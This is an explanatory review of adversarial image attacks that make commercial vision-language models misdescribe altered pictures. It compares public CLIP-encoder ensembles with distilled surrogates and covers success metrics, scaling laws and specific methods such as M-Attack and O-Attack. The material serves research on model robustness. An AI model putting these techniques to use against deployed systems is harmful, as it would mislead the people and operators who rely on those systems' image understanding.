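# Distilled surrogates and public CLIP ensembles in adversarial attacks on closed vision-language models

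## The two kinds of surrogate and how attacks are scored

A vision-language model (VLM), such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, takes images and text and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about documents and screen uploaded pictures. An adversarial attack on a VLM alters an image slightly, so that a person still sees the same picture but the model describes a different one. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered a photograph of a butterfly, and GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 all described a person in bed among cats. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, mention protective uses for these alterations, such as making CAPTCHAs harder, preserving facial privacy and keeping pictures out of AI training.

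Anyone with the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can easily work out the alteration. Outsiders do not have the weights of a commercial VLM, so an attacker computes the image on another model, the surrogate, and hopes that it also misleads the closed model, the target. One option is an open ensemble, in which the attacker attacks several public image encoders together, such as those of the CLIP family. This requires no contact with the target. The other option is a distilled surrogate, a model that the attacker trains to imitate the target's captions or answers, which requires queries, computing and time.

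### From pixels to a caption

The open model LLaVA-OneVision has the usual VLM layout. According to *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), a vision encoder first converts the image into features, which are vectors of numbers that represent its content. A projector then converts these features into the format the language model expects. The user's text is converted separately, and the language model processes the image features and text as one sequence to produce the answer.

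The language model in this design gets all its information about the image from the encoder, so an attacker who can change the encoder's output can change the answer without touching the language model. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that developers often pretrain encoders separately on large datasets, and that the encoders keep their existing weaknesses when they are built into a VLM. An image altered to fool an ordinary image classifier can therefore also fool a VLM's encoder, and the error then carries over into the answer.

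CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to map matching images and captions to nearby vectors. Closeness usually means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Because CLIP's weights are public, anyone can compute how changing a pixel changes the image's vector.

### The perturbation and its budget

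The perturbation is the change the attacker adds to the image. A digital image stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), normally whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the perturbation raises or lowers each value a little. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any value. Most of the experiments on commercial models use ε = 16/255, about 6% of the range.

If a pixel has red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 250, an attacker with this budget can set red anywhere from 104 to 136, green from 48 to 80, and blue from 234 to 255, the top of the scale. None of these changes would be noticeable in a single pixel. But a 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 color values, and the attacker chooses each one separately, which leaves a lot of room for a pattern that an encoder detects and a person mostly overlooks.

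Success rates depend heavily on the budget, so rates measured at different budgets are hardly comparable. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack at budgets of 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255. It succeeded on 26%, 82% and 95% of images against GPT-4o, and on 1%, 5% and 29% against Claude 3.5.

Success rates for attacks with different goals are also not comparable. An untargeted attack only has to make the model give a wrong answer. In Jain and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker looks for the perturbation that moves the output as far as possible from the true answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong answer in advance and looks for the perturbation that moves the output as close to it as possible. This is much harder because few of the many possible wrong answers are close to the chosen one.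 The choice between an open ensemble and a distilled surrogate matters mainly for targeted attacks.

### Why the attacker needs a surrogate

The attacker needs gradients to find a good perturbation. A gradient shows, for each value in the image, how much a small increase would raise or lower a score, such as the similarity between the altered image and the content the attacker wants. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute all 150,528 of these numbers in one backward pass. The attacker then moves each value slightly in the helpful direction, reduces any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats the process a few hundred times.

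For an open ensemble, the score is usually the one that Shahgir and colleagues write down. Let x be the original image, δ the perturbation, y an image that shows the intended content, and E₁ to E_M the M public encoders. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

(1/M) × [ sim(E₁(x + δ), E₁(y)) + … + sim(E_M(x + δ), E_M(y)) ]

while no entry of δ exceeds ε. In words: make the altered picture resemble the intended one as far as possible, on average, in the eyes of all the encoders. The target appears nowhere in the formula.

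Fooling the surrogate itself is easy. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) used one CLIP model to measure how well images matched a chosen sentence. Unrelated photographs scored 0.142 on average, and pictures generated from the sentence scored 0.313. Photographs altered to match the sentence scored 0.570, and each took about 0.6 seconds to make.

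The difficulty is getting an adversarial input computed on one model to succeed on another, which is called transfer. Zhao and colleagues note that transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and the target are. Outsiders do not know how similar a commercial model is to their surrogate because, as Li and colleagues observe, the companies disclose neither the architecture nor the training data. Optimizing harder on the surrogate does not necessarily help either. When Li and colleagues compared several ways of matching the two images, the one that reached the highest similarity on the surrogates had the lowest success on the commercial models, apparently because the perturbation had overfitted to peculiarities of the surrogates that the targets did not share. An open ensemble is one remedy, because a pattern that works on several encoders at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities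 of any one. Distillation is another, because it makes the surrogate more like the target.

An attacker could also estimate gradients from the target's answers instead of computing them on a surrogate. Zhao and colleagues did this with open models as the target. They sent many copies of an image, each with a different small random change, and compared the answers with the intended text to infer which direction of change brought the answers closer to it. Every step requires a new batch of queries. They started from an image already computed on a surrogate, so their attack also used transfer.

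### Three levels of contact with the target

In practice, the two kinds of surrogate differ in how many requests the attacker must send to the target beforehand. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) counts as target queries the requests sent to the target while the attacker is constructing the image, but not the final request that tests it.

At the lowest level, the attacker computes the image on public models without querying the target, then sends it once. Queries to other models do not count. In one version of their attack, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy asked Qwen3-VL, an open model running on their own machines, 121 questions about each image and asked the commercial target none.

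At the middle level, the attacker can send the target a limited number of queries for each image. A second version of the attack puts the same 121 questions to the commercial target itself. It covers 40 patches of the image one at a time, asks three questions about each partly covered image, and asks one more about the whole image. The answers show where the model is easiest to mislead. The queries guide the open ensemble but do not replace it, because the gradients still come from public encoders.

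At the highest level, the attacker collects a large set of the target's captions or answers and trains a surrogate on them. This set is collected once and serves every later attack on that target, whereas the queries used by a per-image method grow with the number of images. If training needs 100,000 queries, for example, an attacker who wants ten images uses 10,000 queries for each. Compared with a method that needs 121 queries per image, the trained surrogate needs fewer in total after about 830 images. But the surrogate is trained to imitate one version of one model. Nie and colleagues warn against reading results from one version as measurements of others in the same family, and a surrogate trained on an older version's answers may have the same limit.

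The term "zero queries" also needs some qualification, because it covers making a single image but not developing the method. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose one parameter of their attack after comparing seven ranges for it on the three commercial models. Li and colleagues used a different step size for Claude 3.5 than for the other targets, presumably based on how Claude had responded in earlier trials. The attacks still take far fewer resources than training a surrogate, but their design draws on some knowledge of the target.

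### How a caption becomes a success rate

A VLM answers in free text, so there is no single wrong label to check for. The common procedure, which Li and colleagues used, has three steps. The target writes a caption for the altered image and another for the intended image. A second language model, the judge, reads the two captions and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. A threshold then turns the score into a success or a failure, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of images that succeed. For N images and a threshold τ,

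ASR(τ) = 100 × (number of images that score above τ) / N.

Suppose the intended image shows a dog catching a frisbee on a beach, and the target model gives three altered images these captions. The captions and scores are invented.

- "A dog runs across wet sand": 0.6
- "Several people play on a beach": 0.4
- "A blurry, abstract picture in blue and yellow": 0.25

For the same images and captions, two of the three attacks succeed at a threshold of 0.3, so the ASR is 67%. At a threshold of 0.5, only the dog attack succeeds, and the ASR is 33%.

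Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if it scores above 0.3. Nie and colleagues require more than 0.5, and Shahgir and colleagues at least 0.5, so an image that scores exactly 0.5 passes only under Shahgir's rule of these two. Both of these groups tell the judge that a score from 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and that a score from 0.3 to 0.5 means the captions are related but not highly similar. A threshold of 0.3 therefore accepts captions that share only a general theme with the intended picture. The instructions don't describe scores between 0.2 and 0.3.

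Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report how much the choice of threshold changes their results. They used four thresholds to score 100 images per model from the version of their attack that queries the target.

| Target | ASR at 0.3 | ASR at 0.5 | ASR at 0.7 | ASR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

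Raising the success threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removes a little over a quarter of the successes against GPT-5 and more than half of those against Claude, so no fixed factor converts one paper's figures into another's.

The same authors had three people judge 300 altered images from the zero-query version of the attack, without seeing the automatic verdicts. The majority agreed with the judge at a threshold of 0.3 on 93.7% of the images, and the overall success rates were close, at 77.7% for the people and 79.3% for the judge. This supports 0.3 as a threshold for whether the description roughly matched what the attacker wanted, though an attacker who needs particular details would want a stricter one. Li and colleagues also labelled each intended image with several keywords and counted how many appeared in the caption. On GPT-4o, where the ASR was 95%, at least a quarter of the keywords appeared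 for 82% of images, at least half for 54%, and all of them for 13%.

The choice of judge also affects the measured ASR. Shahgir and colleagues gave identical captions from six open VLMs to two judges, using a threshold of 0.5 for both. The average ASR was 72.6% with Qwen3.8-27B and 82.4% with GPT-6.1 Terra. The two judges ranked the captions similarly (correlation 0.937), but GPT-6.1 Terra's scores were 0.116 higher on average, which was enough to move many images over the threshold.

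Untargeted attacks need a different success criterion because there is no intended caption to compare with. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), an attack succeeds when the CLIP similarity between image and caption falls below the average for unaltered images. The paper also averages the success rate over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40, so that the result does not depend on a single threshold. Most work on targeted attacks reports the mean similarity score alongside the ASR for much the same reason.

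The choice of images also affects the score. In tests on 12 models, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) found that the original and intended images were, on average, slightly more alike in successful attacks than in failed ones. Many tests are also small. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy calculate that an ASR of 81% on 100 images has a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%.

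If one paper reports an ASR for a distilled surrogate ten points above another paper's ASR for an open ensemble, a more lenient judge could account for the whole difference. A fair test would send images from both kinds of surrogate to the same commercial targets, with the same budget, judge and threshold. No published experiment appears to have done this, so the case for distillation rests on indirect evidence. The practical question is how much knowledge of the target raises the success rate, and what extra resources it requires.

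## Twelve public encoders against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5

The open ensemble grew out of attacks that used one public model at a time. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of using CLIP to make a VLM describe something that was not in the image. Both started from a sentence the attacker wanted the VLM to write. The first moved the altered image's CLIP vector towards the sentence's vector. The second used a public image generator to draw a picture of the sentence, then moved the altered image's vector towards that picture's vector.

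On the surrogate, images altered to match the sentence scored 0.570 for similarity to it, against 0.302 for images altered to match the picture. Picture matching worked better on other models. On the open model MiniGPT-4, answers scored 0.417 for unaltered photographs, 0.443 after sentence matching and 0.522 after picture matching. Zhao and colleagues suspect that sentence matching overfits to the surrogate. The later attacks in this section all compare images with images.

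The gains were uneven, though. With a budget of 8/255, picture matching raised the score from 0.402 to 0.700 on UniDiffuser, whose image encoder is a public CLIP model. On LLaVA it raised the score only from 0.388 to 0.400. A further stage that queried LLaVA itself, in eight steps of 100 queries each, raised the score to 0.542. All the targets were open models.

The same year, *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a new way of combining surrogates on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. A follow-up, *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023), attacked three image encoders at once: CLIP, the encoder of the open model BLIP-2, and an ordinary vision transformer. The untargeted attack pushed the image's vector away from its original position and succeeded if the chatbot misidentified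 the main object. With 100 images and a budget of 16/255, it succeeded on 22% of them against Bard, 26% against Bing Chat, 45% against GPT-4V and 86% against Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Bing Chat also refused 30% of the images.

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of encoders in a trial of only 20 images. Attacks made with one encoder succeeded on 0% to 5% of the images, those made with two on 10% to 15%, and those made with all three on 20%, or four images. On the full image set, attacks made with three whole open VLMs succeeded 10% of the time, less than half the rate for three encoders. Dong and colleagues suggest that commercial and open models have similar encoders but very different language models.

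Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested targeted attacks in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*. With four CLIP encoders and a limit of 16/255 on the change to each pixel, a conventional attack made GPT-4V mention the target picture's main object for 35% of images, and Gemini for 12%. Their own method, which uses a generative model to build the change into the image and has no fixed pixel limit, reached 37% and 17%.

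In the same experiments, the success rate depended heavily on how the attacker combined the encoders. Averaging the four CLIP models succeeded on 3.5% of images against LLaVA. The conventional attack that Guo and colleagues used on GPT-4V succeeded on 89.5% with the same four models. That attack coordinates the encoders and randomly transforms the image at each step. A weak result for an open ensemble may therefore come from the algorithm rather than from a lack of knowledge about the target.

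### Combining twelve encoders

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked how attacks change when the ensemble grows well beyond three or four models. They treat transfer as a problem of generalisation. Just as a language model trained on more text predicts new text better, an adversarial image computed on more surrogates might work better on a model outside the ensemble.

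The attack uses the usual objective of maximising, within the budget ε, the cosine similarity between the altered image and a picture of the intended object, averaged over the ensemble's T encoders. The sign in the paper's equation is confusing because, as written, the equation minimises the similarity, which would push the image away from the object. The accompanying text explains that the function is usually a cosine loss, which falls as similarity rises, and that the aim is to bring the two vectors closer together.

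An average can hide an uneven result. Suppose three encoders give similarities of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.20 for one altered image, and 0.45, 0.43 and 0.42 for another. Both average 0.43, but the first image mainly exploits one encoder, while the second partly succeeds on all three and is more likely to work on an unknown fourth.

Large ensembles also run into what Liu and colleagues call gradient conflict, where the gradients of different encoders can point in very different directions. When they averaged the gradients of up to 30 image classifiers, the average shrank towards zero as they added models, and the optimization stalled. They conjecture that the gradients of normally trained models have little to do with the content of the image and point in more or less random directions.

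Suppose, for simplicity, that the 12 encoders' gradients each have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, as random directions nearly are in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Their average has length 1/√12, or about 0.29. Even if the average is scaled back up to length 1, a step along it improves each encoder's score by only about 29% as much as an equally long step along that encoder's own gradient.

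Liu and colleagues use the Common Weakness Attack to deal with this, the method that Chen and colleagues had tried on Bard. It takes a small step along the first model's gradient, computes the second model's gradient at the new position, and continues through the ensemble, rather than averaging all the gradients at one point. It then moves the image in the direction of the total displacement. Chen and colleagues show that this procedure favours images at which the models' gradients agree. The attack also favours images whose score barely changes when the pixels shift a little, because they are more likely to keep working on a different model.

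When the target was a vision transformer and most of the surrogates had a different architecture, Chen and colleagues found that coordinating the gradients raised the success rate by nearly 30 points over averaging them. They explain that the ensemble contained one model similar to the target, and that the other models' gradients had outweighed its own in the average. The same would presumably happen to a distilled surrogate if an attacker averaged its gradients with those of a dozen public encoders.

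Coordinating the encoders takes computing time. Liu and colleagues combined the Common Weakness Attack with random changes to the image's frequencies. When Guo and colleagues timed this combination on four encoders, it took 1,225 seconds per image on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 69 seconds for plain averaging. Liu and colleagues used three times as many encoders but far fewer steps, so their times may have been quite different. The attacker doesn't need to query the target model for any of this work, but has to repeat it for every image.

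### Scores on the commercial models

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues took 100 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and tried to make VLMs identify them as images of a cat, a car, a ship, a deer or a bird. The VLMs included six commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Hunyuan-Vision and Qwen-VL Plus.

GPT-4 scored the descriptions on two metrics. Under the stricter metric, the description had to state that the object was present and could not mention noise, poor quality or signs of modification. Under the looser metric, it only had to mention the object. The table gives the looser scores, first at a budget of 8/255 and then at 16/255.

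| Target | Cat | Car | Ship | Deer | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% / 99% | 22% / 52% | 57% / 91% | 40% / 89% | 56% / 97% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68% / 99% | 23% / 55% | 59% / 92% | 38% / 86% | 61% / 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% / 91% | 18% / 42% | 41% / 79% | 37% / 74% | 38% / 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% / 92% | 16% / 50% | 35% / 82% | 29% / 82% | 38% / 83% |
| Hunyuan-Vision | 58% / 95% | 23% / 53% | 59% / 90% | 42% / 88% | 52% / 95% |
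| Qwen-VL Plus | 75% / 98% | 28% / 54% | 65% / 91% | 52% / 92% | 69% / 97% |

At the larger budget, the average success rate over the five objects is 86% for GPT-4o and 73% for Claude 3.5. The paper's summary gives a rate above 90% for GPT-4o, which is true of cats, ships and birds but not of the average. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released several newer generations, so these scores describe models from 2024.

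Cars were much harder than any other object on every model. Deer did far better than cars, which does not fit what Liu and colleagues suggest in an earlier experiment, that models recognise some labels, such as deer, less readily than others. A description that mentions "a vehicle" might fail the question about a car, but the paper does not test this. The choice of object changed GPT-4o's result by 47 points at the larger budget, more than many of the differences between attack methods.

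The looser metric also counts a caption as a success if it describes the picture as noisy and distorted but mentions something like a cat. Under the stricter metric, at 8/255, the attack succeeded on more than 30% of images for most objects, and Liu and colleagues reported a difference of about 10 points between the two metrics. Neither metric requires the rest of the scene to match, so a score of 99% for "cat" cannot be compared with the caption-similarity rates that Li and colleagues reported.

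Liu and colleagues also say that their success rate is 40% higher than in the Bard experiments. The two sets of experiments differ in target models, attack goal and success criterion as well as in the number of encoders, so we can infer little from this comparison about what the extra encoders contributed.

### A faint picture of the object

The perturbations may help explain why the attack transferred. With one surrogate and a budget of 8/255, Zhao and colleagues found nothing in the perturbation that resembled the intended content, either by eye or with a captioning model. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations looked more like the intended object as the ensemble grew. With a budget of 64/255, the images they computed on 64 classifiers showed cat fur, antlers, feathers and the cargo on ships.

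At such a large budget, the attack in effect draws the object onto the image. Liu and colleagues argue that the original image already starts to lose influence as the budget rises from 8/255 to 16/255. If so, part of the jump in the table comes from a faint cat that any competent model could detect, even one whose encoder has little in common with CLIP. An attacker who relies on content that all models recognise gains less from a surrogate that imitates one of them. Knowledge of the target model would matter more at small budgets, where the attack has less room to draw the object.

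### What doubling the ensemble buys

Liu and colleagues first measured the effect of ensemble size on image classifiers, where they could choose from 64 surrogates. They drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 models and computed targeted attacks at a budget of 8/255. The success rate on classifiers outside the ensemble followed

ASR = α log T + C.

Here C is the success rate with a single surrogate, and α determines how much each doubling adds. According to Liu and colleagues, C varies with the settings, the architecture and the object, while for a given object α depends on the target model. The mean squared error of the fit was between 0.0023 and 0.0040 on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical miss of 5 or 6 percentage points. Results for small ensembles varied widely depending on which models were in them.

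The pattern continued when CLIP encoders replaced the classifiers and the attacks targeted VLMs under the stricter metric. It held only for algorithms that reduce the conflict between gradients. Ordinary averaging also improved with more models, but by less and without the clean logarithmic trend.

The paper's figures show the slopes but don't give values for α, so the following numbers are hypothetical. If each doubling adds 8 points and an ensemble of 12 encoders succeeds on 58% of images, then 24 encoders would reach 66%, 48 would reach 74%, and 192 would reach 90%. Going from 12 encoders to 24 takes twelve extra models and roughly doubles the computing time for every image, but adds the same 8 points as going from one encoder to two.

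Under the same assumption, a thirteenth encoder would add 8 × log₂(13/12), or about 0.9 points. A distilled surrogate no more useful than another public encoder would add about as much, which could hardly justify the queries and training. To justify them, the surrogate would have to resemble the target much more closely than the public encoders do.

The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it has no upper limit and a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to lower the budget to 2/255 to see the trend, because the success rate quickly reached 100% at larger budgets. Except for cars, the scores at 16/255 are already so high that extra encoders would help little.

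Returns diminished sooner in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which attacks AI agents that are supposed to respect price limits. It reports success rates against GPT-4o of 13% and 16% with single surrogates, 41% with both, 43% with a third added and 45% with a fourth. Going from one surrogate to two added at least 25 points, and going from two to four added only 4, whereas a logarithmic law would predict equal gains. The surrogates were whole open VLMs and the paper calls the figures descriptive, so they are weak evidence against the law for CLIP encoders. But they show that a few well-chosen models can capture most of the benefit.

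*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used much larger collections of CLIP encoders to compute a single perturbation that works on many different images. Transfer improved as the pool grew from 16 to 32 to 64 encoders. To save computation, the attack used only a quarter of the pool at each step, favouring encoders that the current perturbation had not yet fooled and occasionally returning to those it had used least. Even one encoder per step was enough for the perturbation to transfer widely. Doubling the pool therefore need not double the computation.

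### Why the encoders are not independent draws

Liu and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem. It compares the altered image that works best on average across a large population of models with the image an attacker finds using only T models. If the T models are independent random draws from the population, and the attacker's image approaches the best one as T grows, the distance between the two images shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The gap in average loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so doubling the ensemble halves it.

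The theorem is separate from the logarithmic law, in which every doubling adds the same number of points. It concerns the loss, while the law describes a success rate that Liu and colleagues measured over a limited range. They call the theorem a sign of convergence and say it is not directly related to the measured results. They also acknowledge that their classifiers were not independent draws, since all were public models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

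The twelve encoders are closely related too. Eleven are vision transformers. Seven were trained on the same dataset, LAION-2B, and three on another, DataComp-1B. The remaining two are OpenAI's original CLIP and a SigLIP model, a variant of CLIP with a different training loss. A pattern that exploits a quirk of LAION-2B could therefore fool those seven encoders and still fail on a model trained on other data.

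Statistics offers a rough way to see the effect. When T quantities all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as reliable as an average of

T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, twelve encoders are worth 5.7 independent encoders, and 24 are worth 7.3. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve are worth 1.8 and 24 are worth 1.9, so doubling the ensemble would achieve almost nothing. The true correlation between the encoders' errors is unknown, and these values only illustrate the range.

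The theorem guarantees the best image only for the population from which the surrogates come, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the encoders in GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 belong to the population of public CLIP encoders. If a commercial encoder responds to images differently from all the public ones, adding more of them brings the attacker closer to an image that is best for the wrong group of models. Information about the target could help close the gap between that image and the best one for the target, though the high scores at 16/255 suggest that the gap was small for most of these objects.

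The composition of the ensemble can matter as much as its size. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches, and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found that attacks transfer worst between encoders with different patch sizes. Encoders with 32-pixel patches worked best against Claude 3.7, while those with 14- and 16-pixel patches worked better against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Li and colleagues had seen a similar split when they replaced one CLIP model with BLIP-2. Success rose against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but fell against Claude 3.5.

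An attacker can learn which patch sizes work best against a target only from the target's responses. Without those responses, a mix of sizes is a reasonable choice. The final ensemble in *Pushing the Frontier* has four CLIP encoders that cover all three sizes, and Nie and colleagues used only three encoders in their attacks on 2026 commercial models.

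## Three CLIP encoders against the commercial models of 2026

Liu and colleagues made the attack stronger by adding encoders. From 2025, several groups kept the ensemble at three CLIP models and changed the score that the attack maximises. Two of the models come from OpenAI, one with 16-pixel image patches and the other with 32-pixel patches. The third is larger, uses 14-pixel patches and was trained on LAION-2B. Because the surrogates stayed the same, any improvement by a newer attack on the same target comes from the method, not from surrogates that resemble the target more closely.

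### Matching random crops

Li and colleagues began by examining attacks that had failed on commercial models. The perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image and had little recognisable detail. About 20% of the models' answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", which suggests that the models detected something unusual but could not identify it.

At every step, M-Attack takes a random crop covering between half and all of the altered image and enlarges it to full size. It then adjusts the image to move the crop's CLIP vector towards that of a random crop of the target image. A pattern that works only in one exact position is of little use, because the next crop shifts it. The attack therefore has to build up details that an encoder recognises in many different crops. Most of these details collect near the centre, where the crops overlap.

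M-Attack works better with larger crops. With crops of 10% to 40% of the image, it succeeded on 57% of images against GPT-4o and on none against Claude 3.5. With crops of 50% to 100%, it succeeded on 95% and 26%, respectively. Cropping the altered image contributed most of the benefit, and cropping the target image added little.

At a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of 100 images against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and on 94% against o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It succeeded on only 37% against Claude 3.7. In the same comparison, the method that Dong and colleagues had used on Bard succeeded on 9% against GPT-4o.

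The most useful encoder also depended on the target here. Removing the LAION model cut the success rate on GPT-4o from 95% to 66%. Removing the 32-pixel model barely changed the success rate on GPT-4o but cut it from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5.

Random cropping also makes M-Attack's updates keep changing direction. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* traces this to the fixed grid that vision transformers use to divide an image into patches. Moving the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch, so the gradients of two crops can be almost at right angles even when the crops share most of their pixels.

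M-Attack-V2, from the same laboratory as M-Attack, averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a useful direction that all crops share and noise with variance σ², and that the noise in different crops has an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the average over K crops is then at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρσ².

With ten crops and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, at most 19% of the noise variance remains. M-Attack-V2 also adds a fourth CLIP encoder and two photographs similar to the intended image, so that the attack aims at a small group of similar pictures instead of a single one. After 100 steps, it did better than M-Attack did after 500 on all six commercial models tested.

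### Matching patches as well as the whole

A CLIP encoder produces one vector for the whole image and one for each patch. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches has 14 × 14 = 196 patch vectors. M-Attack uses only the vector for the whole crop, while FOA-Attack, also from 2025, matches the patch vectors too.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes FOA-Attack as sorting similar patch vectors into clusters and taking the centre of each. The attack then uses optimal transport, a method for pairing up two sets with the least total mismatch, to match the clusters of the altered image with those of the target image. It also adjusts the weight of each encoder as it runs.

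Yuan and colleagues object that neighbouring patches share much of their information, so the cluster centres largely repeat what the whole-image vector already contains. Their FRA-Attack splits the sequence of patch vectors into components that change slowly from patch to patch and components that change quickly. It matches only the strongest of the fast-changing components, which carry more of the fine detail. It also smooths the gradient before each step, because the finest patterns in a gradient tend to be specific to one encoder.

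With the same three encoders, 1,000 image pairs and a threshold of 0.5, FRA-Attack succeeded on 44.5% of images against GPT-5.4 and 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6. FOA-Attack reached 27.3% and 51.3%. Removing either the new patch matching or the smoothing lowered FRA-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 by about 6 points, but on Gemini 3 Flash it did slightly better without the smoothing.

### Matching several layers and penalising disagreement

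All these attacks take their vectors from the encoder's last layer. Nie and colleagues tested whether earlier layers might transfer better. They compared layers using centered kernel alignment, which is high when images that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other, even if the two layers' vectors have different lengths. On 1,000 captioned photographs, several late layers of CLIP's image encoder matched its text encoder about as well as the last layer did. The closest match between the largest CLIP model and the open model InternVL-3.5 also came before the last layer.

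O-Attack matches the last 15 layers of the large encoder and the last four of each smaller one. It randomly switches off parts of the encoders, and more of them as the attack goes on, so that the altered image does not depend on any one internal detail. It also moves the altered image towards GPT-written captions of the intended picture and away from GPT-written captions of the original.

The remaining change concerns the average. With three encoders and ten crops, every step produces 30 similarity scores. O-Attack maximises

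mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and it adds a similar term for the captions.

The penalty lowers an image's result when its scores are uneven. In the earlier example, two images both averaged 0.43, one with scores of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.20 and the other with 0.45, 0.43 and 0.42. With λ = 1, the uneven image drops to 0.32 while the even one stays at 0.43, so the even one ranks higher in the attack.

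Nie and colleagues also prove when this should help on an unknown model. Suppose the target responds like a weighted mix of the three encoders, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and let κ be the average of (3wᵢ − 1)². The image's score on the target is then at least

mean − √κ × standard deviation.

If the target behaves like an equal mix of the second and third encoders and ignores the first, κ is 0.5. The formula then guarantees a score of at least 0.20 for the uneven image and at least 0.42 for the even one.

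The guarantee holds only if the target is close to some mix of the surrogates, and Nie and colleagues note that their comparison of layers does not establish this. A distilled surrogate would be most useful when no mix of the existing surrogates is close to the target, because adding it to the ensemble could create one that is.

### Ten models and the same three encoders

Nie and colleagues tested the attacks on ten models they class as frontier commercial systems, though the weights of some, such as Kimi K2.5, are public. They used 1,000 image pairs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. M-Attack, FOA-Attack and O-Attack used the same three encoders, and M-Attack-V2 used its usual four.

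| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 50.1% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 41.4% | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 52.2% | 67.8% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 37.6% | 51.4% | 64.6% |
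| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 58.1% | 83.0% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 40.6% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | 36.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 77.1% |

O-Attack more than doubled M-Attack's average without querying the targets during optimization, and beat it by 48 points on GPT-5.4. Its lead over M-Attack-V2 varied much more between models, from 31 points on GPT-5.4 to 5 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2 on GLM-4.6V. Other groups report somewhat different figures for the older attacks; Yuan and colleagues, for example, measured 23.4% for M-Attack on GPT-5.4.

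Nie and colleagues tested which changes mattered by removing parts of O-Attack and running it on the first six models in the table. The full attack averaged 81.4%. The average fell to 71.2% when the attack no longer switched off parts of the encoders, and to 64.2% without the captions. With only the variance penalty and the averaging over crops, it was 59.8%, compared with 39.7% for M-Attack. The reduced versions have whole-number rates on every model, which suggests that each was tested on about 100 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

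The captions added 17 points to O-Attack's score. Without them, it would not have beaten M-Attack-V2, which uses no captions and averaged 69.2% on the same six models.

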